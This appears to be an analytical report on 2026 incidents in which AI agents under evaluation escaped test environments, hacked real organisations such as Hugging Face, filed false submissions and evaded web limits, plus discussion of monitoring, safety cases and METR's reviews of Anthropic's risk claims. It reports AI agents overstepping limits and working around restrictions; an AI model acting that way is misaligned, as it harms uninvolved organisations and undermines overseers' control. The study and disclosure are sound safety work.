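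Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes agents that ran commands on someone else's server, reached restricted data and got around limits on their own web access. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and is changing how it trains Claude. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

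The tip took so long to find partly because Anthropic was searching its old test records in order of risk, starting in July with cybersecurity tests and leaving tests like this one until last. That order was sensible, but it left the low-risk tests running. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August, after the search had begun. All were incomplete, and officials processed none.

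### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic began searching its records because of an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. While looking for a solution to the test problem, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and puts it at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That is about three actions a minute, day and night, too many for a person to approve one by one.

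PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team discovered unusual activity by the models, while Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. The two teams then contacted each other. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, so someone had noticed within a week of its start, and OpenAI named its models as the cause on 21 July.

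In its technical report, OpenAI lists changes including stronger network protections, more monitoring and alerting, revised training, and a central process for handling incidents. It is also expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

The Hugging Face attack was apparently one of many incidents. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Bonta's press release gives the number as "at least 80".

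The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The rate would be one in 1,250 if it ran 100,000 tests, but one in 125,000 if it ran ten million. The count also leaves out any incidents that OpenAI missed. The public had heard about far fewer than 80. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, though a single report could cover several incidents and the two counts may use different definitions.

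### Break-ins that nobody saw

Anthropic started its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

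Anthropic had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's network. It told Claude there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. On 27 July, Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, the three affected organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing.

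In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The first search had missed the break-in because some of the records were overlooked. Anthropic found those records in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently.

| Incident | Who first noticed | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face | At most 7 days |
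| False police tip, July | Anthropic, searching old logs | 72 days |
| Earliest of the three break-ins, April | Anthropic, searching old test records | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Fourth break-in, January | Anthropic, assembling records for METR | 6 to 8 months |

The runs behind the four break-ins each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person alerted in the first hour could have stopped most of the activity. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, apart from some high-risk tests, the company generally ran automated reviews only after the fact and on only a sample of test records.

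Anthropic has since built an automated monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved its riskiest tests to better-isolated systems. Outside testers of unreleased models must now check that an environment is sealed before each test and tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

The companies' incidents were partly connected. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company. SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that this also happened during a test run by Irregular. Meta blamed the hack on a "misconfiguration". One supplier's mistake can therefore expose several companies.

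### Why a falling count can mislead

People can record an intervention only if they notice that something needs one. The number they record is therefore

recorded interventions = events that needed intervention × detection rate.

Suppose 100 events need intervention in one year and people notice 80 of them. The next year, 90 events need it and people notice 45. Recorded interventions have fallen by 44 per cent, but the number of events that needed intervention has fallen by only 10 per cent. The number of events that nobody noticed has risen from 20 to 45.

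Most of the apparent improvement comes from worse detection. Events fall by only 10 per cent, from 100 to 90, but the detection rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, so recorded interventions fall by about 44 per cent, from 80 to 45. Someone who saw only the recorded totals could not tell this from a year in which detection stayed at 80 per cent and events fell from 100 to about 56.

Recorded interventions can also rise while agents improve, if people notice a larger share of the events. If they notice 20 of 100 events one year and 72 of 90 the next, recorded interventions more than triple even though there were fewer events. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from zero to four between July and September because the company looked for them, and all four had happened before the search began. OpenAI's 80 incidents could likewise reflect careful monitoring as well as poor control.

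Late discovery also makes the most recent months look better than they were. If every incident took 72 days to find, as the police tip did, a chart drawn on 1 October would show no incidents after 21 July, even if some had occurred.

If companies are monitoring their agents much more closely than before, a future fall in recorded incidents may well reflect a real decline. Checking this would require measuring the detection rate as well as counting incidents. Anthropic's first search found three of the four known break-ins, which gives a rough detection rate of 75 per cent, though with only four cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

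Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident as serious. This makes it less likely that many similar break-ins remain hidden in those records. But the automated search could have missed kinds of incidents it is bad at recognising, and another search using the same methods would miss them too.

Anthropic also found all four break-ins, but none early enough to step in, which is what matters for control. In one, a public software site's own security systems removed a harmful file after about an hour. In another, the model stopped by itself.

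Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents it analysed in depth. The new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A set of monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most. Like planting errors for a human reviewer, this test measures detection directly, but it is easier than real monitoring because Anthropic already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

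### Mistakes and overreach

Some of these incidents came from limited skill. In one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before submitting them. According to Novaknown, Claude submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. A model that understood websites better would make this mistake less often.

The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, which suggests it didn't realise that real people would receive it. Better judgement would help, but so would a rule against submitting anything.

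In other cases the agent was skilled enough to do something nobody had authorised. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A weaker agent might have been stuck. Anthropic now advises its testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

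Anthropic's first report offered some evidence that better models overreach less. Of the three models involved, the oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. In later work, its researchers reran the newest model from points in the same record, and it usually continued the attack. They concluded that the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

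A simulated version of one incident gives better evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original case, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

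The improvement may have come from changes in training, as Anthropic suspects, rather than from greater skill. The company found that adding training on good behaviour made a model less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence. When it instead trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, the model became more willing to attack outside systems in simulations. The model's general ability presumably changed little, so the difference came mainly from what the training rewarded.

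Clear limits can help too. When researchers added clues to Opus 4.7's record that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Greater skill also makes each overreach more effective. Even if the newer models overreach in 30 of 100 comparable situations instead of 80, the total harm will be the same when each attempt does about 2.7 times as much damage, or when companies put agents in about 2.7 times as many such situations. So skill alone is a poor reason to expect fewer unauthorised actions. Training and explicit limits have better evidence behind them, but people have to build and test them.

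How often an agent overreaches also depends on its opportunities. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's own search of 141,006 runs had found break-ins in only six. The tests differed in other ways, but a low rate among agents with little access does not guarantee a low rate once they have more.

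### Was the harm minimal?

Anthropic describes the effects of the actions in its October report as minimal, which seems right on the known facts. It considers the earlier break-ins more serious, but stresses that it had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. It believes the safeguards in its released products would have blocked the behaviour. It found no sign that Claude tried to hide its actions or pursue a goal of its own.

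Disclosure has also led to discoveries. OpenAI's July announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic published its findings within a week and urged other companies to look too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he praised its help with the investigation.

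Critics reply that the companies should have prevented the incidents or at least noticed them sooner. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 15 states had demanded transparency from OpenAI and accused it of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) adds that the states think OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

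In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

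OpenAI's security team did notice the unusual activity, so the accusation of a complete lack of oversight is too strong. But the critics are right that small harm is weak evidence of control. A police spam filter stopped the false tip, and Hugging Face's own defenders stopped the intrusion on its systems. The company whose agent caused the problem provided neither protection, and the next organisation affected may have weaker defences. Even if none of OpenAI's 80 incidents had caused severe harm, the true rate of severe harm among such incidents could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

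A company's first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that they were real, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. Its willingness to publish the correction supports the case for disclosure. But outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR, which saw examples withheld from the public, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

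Companies could make their claims easier to check by publishing, for every incident, when it began, when someone noticed it, and whether that person worked for the company. If its new live monitor works as intended, Anthropic should notice the incidents the monitor covers within minutes instead of months.

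## Anthropic's low-risk claim of 2026: limited capability as the safeguard

People who are reassured by how often agents need correcting assume that a system that can't finish ordinary work alone can't cause a catastrophe alone either. AI companies make a more careful version of this argument when they assess their own models. Anthropic relied on it in August 2026, and METR's reviewers accepted the company's conclusion mainly because they thought its models weren't yet capable of catastrophic harm.

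### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

California asks self-driving companies for a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out what one could look like for advanced AI. It describes four kinds of argument and illustrates them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system | What would defeat the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
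| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Growing capability |
| Control | Is in jail | Could cause one, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it | A way around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | A situation unlike those in the tests |
| Deference | Is no threat, according to the head of security | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser | A mistaken or dishonest adviser |

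An inability argument still works even if the model is badly behaved and every safeguard fails. But it requires systematic tests, not just watching a model struggle. For example, to test whether a model could copy itself to outside computers and earn enough money to keep running, a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, first lists the strategies the model could use. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests of the skills those strategies require, such as opening an account on a website that pays for small online jobs.

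If the model fails, the developer trains it on human demonstrations of the task and tests it again, because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, or may deliberately underperform. The developer must also argue that the model won't acquire the missing skill while it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers.

Records of everyday interventions meet few of these conditions. Nobody chose the tasks to represent a dangerous plan or trained the agent to do its best at them.

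Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task itself. They rate this testing as practical and potentially strong, but expect it to stop working for very capable systems. For example, a system that could automate half of all intellectual work could probably also support itself online.

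*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same forecast and adds that developers don't yet have well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument. Developers will need those methods when their models become more dangerous.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. The company assessed several dangers, including misalignment, meaning reasoning or behaviour, other than honest mistakes, that is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models on. A misaligned model with enough access could undermine safety research, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers.

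Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating in February had been "very low". In another assessment, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The August rating rests on eight claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without getting caught. Others are about trustworthiness, such as the claim that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, or about control, such as the claim that Anthropic would probably limit the harm.

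The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the assessment in detail in his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report*. He explains that the evidence for the first claim is that the models are poor at complex reasoning they don't write down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He also points out that, by Anthropic's account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, a clean record would no longer be good evidence that it behaves well, and monitors would no longer reliably catch it.

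Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it overlooked the break-ins in its cybersecurity tests until it searched the old records. This is a good objection to the claims about control, but a weaker one to the first claim, because Claude had apparently not tried to hide anything.

### Why METR agreed

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and had doubts about its monitoring. These criticisms are consistent with their conclusion, since models with limited capabilities can pose little risk even when safeguards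 are weak.

The reviewers were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance beforehand that the risk is higher than "low", and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would detect a higher risk nine times in ten, a verdict of "low" cuts that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would detect a higher risk only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent, so the verdict is weak evidence that the risk is low.

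Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their criticism therefore applies to the case Anthropic wrote down, and the company may have better evidence that it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

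Anthropic has partly fixed the problem of access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR evaluators would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of the evaluators' risk analysis. The October review began before this arrangement and did not benefit from it.

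METR had relied on limited capability before. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it thought the model could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model wasn't very capable.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the claim because later tests indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research, as did the absence of any reports of the model automating a major field.

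About a year of progress separates Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from the models of July 2026. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. So if METR was right both times, Claude Opus 4's safety margin was more than tenfold. That counts in favour of inability arguments, because anyone who had guessed in 2025 that the margin was eightfold would have raised the alarm too early. But progress since then has used up about tenfold of the margin, and neither review gives a figure for what is left.

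### How much notice a margin gives

Suppose a model's capability must grow by a factor *M* before it could cause a catastrophe, and capability doubles every *d* months. The time until then is

notice = *d* × log₂(*M*).

An eightfold margin is three doublings. It lasts about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and 21 months at 7 months per doubling, which was METR's original estimate.

| Growth needed (*M*) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
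|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 8-fold | 21 months | 11 months | 5.4 months |
| 32-fold | 35 months | 18 months | 9 months |

Notice grows with the logarithm of the margin, so a large margin gives less notice than it seems to. Raising the margin from 8-fold to 32-fold adds only about seven months of notice at the current pace. Halving the doubling time halves the notice for any margin.

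Some of that time passes before anyone outside the company can respond. METR published its review 97 days, or 3.2 months, after the date Anthropic's assessment describes. With a 3.6-month doubling time, an eightfold margin would have left 7.6 months after the review, and a twofold margin would have left less than two weeks.

The notice also has to be long enough for a company to build a replacement for the margin. If the company needs six months to develop and test monitoring that would work against a more capable model, 11 months' notice is enough only if it starts within the first five. It might start later, because a shrinking margin causes no harm until it is gone, and the company may not know how fast the margin is shrinking.

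### Why nobody knows the size of the margin

Measuring a margin requires tasks that are too hard for the model but easier than causing the catastrophe. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate major research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on mistakes it had seen, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing the wrong measures of success. Such mistakes are useful evidence, but they can't be converted into a numerical margin such as eightfold.

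Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

The threshold at the other end of the margin is also unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of whether its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gives experts dangerous help with biology. He agrees that the results do not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate how far the model is from the threshold.

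The same tests show that capability may not be a single quantity. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Opus 5.5 would take 8.4 working days to reproduce without the model, and that the work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15. By that measure, the help had nearly doubled in value, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The ranking of models can depend on the test. METR found that Claude Mythos 5 generally did better on hard software tasks than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But in figures that Mowshowitz cites from the August report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Mythos Preview 54.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, although it was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index.

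Different skills need separate calculations. Suppose one harmful plan requires both hacking and long-term planning. The model already hacks well enough, but its planning must improve eightfold and doubles every 7 months, so this plan is 21 months away. Another plan requires hacking and persuasion. Persuasion must improve fourfold and doubles every 3.6 months, so this plan is about 7 months away. Each plan becomes possible once the model acquires the last skill the plan requires, and the company has until the first plan becomes possible, which is about 7 months.

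Either date could come sooner if the model makes up for a weak skill by trying many times or by getting help from a person.

The margin can shrink even if the model stays the same. In one of its sabotage risk assessments, Anthropic wrote that serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. So when a company stops reviewing a model's work, it reduces *M*, because the model needs less skill to cause harm unnoticed.

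### Faster progress, and a threshold met

METR had wider access than the October reviewers when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz gives the estimated speed-up as about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3.

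ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. That summary is broader than the finding, which doesn't cover tasks that call for judgement.

If a doubling time of 3.6 months describes the period before the speed-up, doubling the pace cuts it to 1.8 months, and an eightfold margin lasts 5.4 months instead of 11. But METR's latest figure of 3.6 months may already include some of the speed-up, and halving it would then count that part twice. The right-hand column of the notice table is therefore a pessimistic case.

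Even without a sudden jump, AI that speeds up AI research could make each doubling shorter than the last. If every doubling took 20 per cent less time than the one before, three doublings would take 3.6 + 2.9 + 2.3 = 8.8 months.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

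Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration at double the pace of progress before AI assistance. Anthropic concluded in August that the July models had not crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

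When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again decided that the model did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's tests gave some support to both sides. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

A day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows either basis. Acting on a forecast makes sense when there may be only a few months' notice, because a company that waits for proof loses time it needs to build safeguards.

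### The case that institutions keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would dispute how this calculation frames the problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

They first distinguish what a model can do from what people let it do. A model capable of moving money can't empty a bank's accounts if the bank gives it no access to payments and requires two employees to approve each transfer. Organisations can also use methods that other industries developed for dangerous machinery, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit. On this view, the bank can increase *M*, which depends as much on the bank as on the model.

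They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. They distinguish three stages, summarised in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell: invention, turning an invention into a useful product, and diffusion, in which the product spreads through society. Benchmarks mostly track invention. Unreliable systems make serious mistakes, so careful organisations test them first and give them more responsibility gradually. When people intervene during this process, the organisation learns where its systems fail before it depends on them.

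Radiology is a good example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in many jobs, with people spending a growing share of their work controlling AI.

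Some evidence from AI agents also supports them. OpenAI's agents are much less dependable at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Anthropic's break-ins began with a deployment mistake, which the company could address without a breakthrough in AI safety.

The argument is weakest for AI companies. A hospital may take years to adopt a model, but Anthropic could use Model 2 for its own research without selling it to anyone. We therefore can't rely on the slow spread of AI through the economy for warning of what happens inside the company that builds it. AI companies have also adopted agents quickly even though the agents are unreliable, and people pay little attention to much of the code those agents write.

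Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that an AI company is also an institution and can restrict its own models as a bank does. But safety then depends on a few companies choosing to slow down work that their competitors are speeding up. Outside pressure may help, since without METR's review the public would have had only Anthropic's own account of how good its monitoring was.

The two sides disagree more deeply about very capable systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of how people and AI will divide the work to "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Their critics think such systems are possible and could get around circuit breakers and approval rules. If the critics are right, institutional control also depends partly on limited capability, though it should last longer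 than a margin with no safeguards behind it.

### What each side expects to observe

The two views lead to different expectations for the next few years. The expectations below are inferences from each side's arguments, not published forecasts.

| | If limited capability is the main protection | If institutions are the main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-specified tasks | Keep rising fast | May rise just as fast |
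| Gap between benchmarks and dependable work | Mostly closes within a few years | Lasts much longer, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Human supervision | Shrinks as models improve, because it slows the work | Changes form and takes up more of people's jobs |
| Serious incidents | Get worse as models improve, even at careful companies | Happen mostly at careless companies, and become rarer once they fix their systems |

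Fast progress on benchmarks, including the acceleration METR found, therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and one disappointing model doesn't either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release disappointed many people. They thought one product update should hardly change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

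Incidents at careful companies would be better evidence. If Anthropic's live monitor keeps catching escapes within minutes while its models become several times as capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's position will look stronger. If new models begin to get past monitors that stopped older ones, the older models' limited capability will turn out to have been much of the reason the risk was low. Anthropic would also have to publish how often its monitors fail in deliberate tests for this record to be meaningful.

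Future risk ratings will be harder to interpret, since a rating can stay at "low" either because safeguards have improved or because the company has changed its definitions. In its August report, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons. Mowshowitz considers some of the new wording reasonable, but he expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading AI company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.
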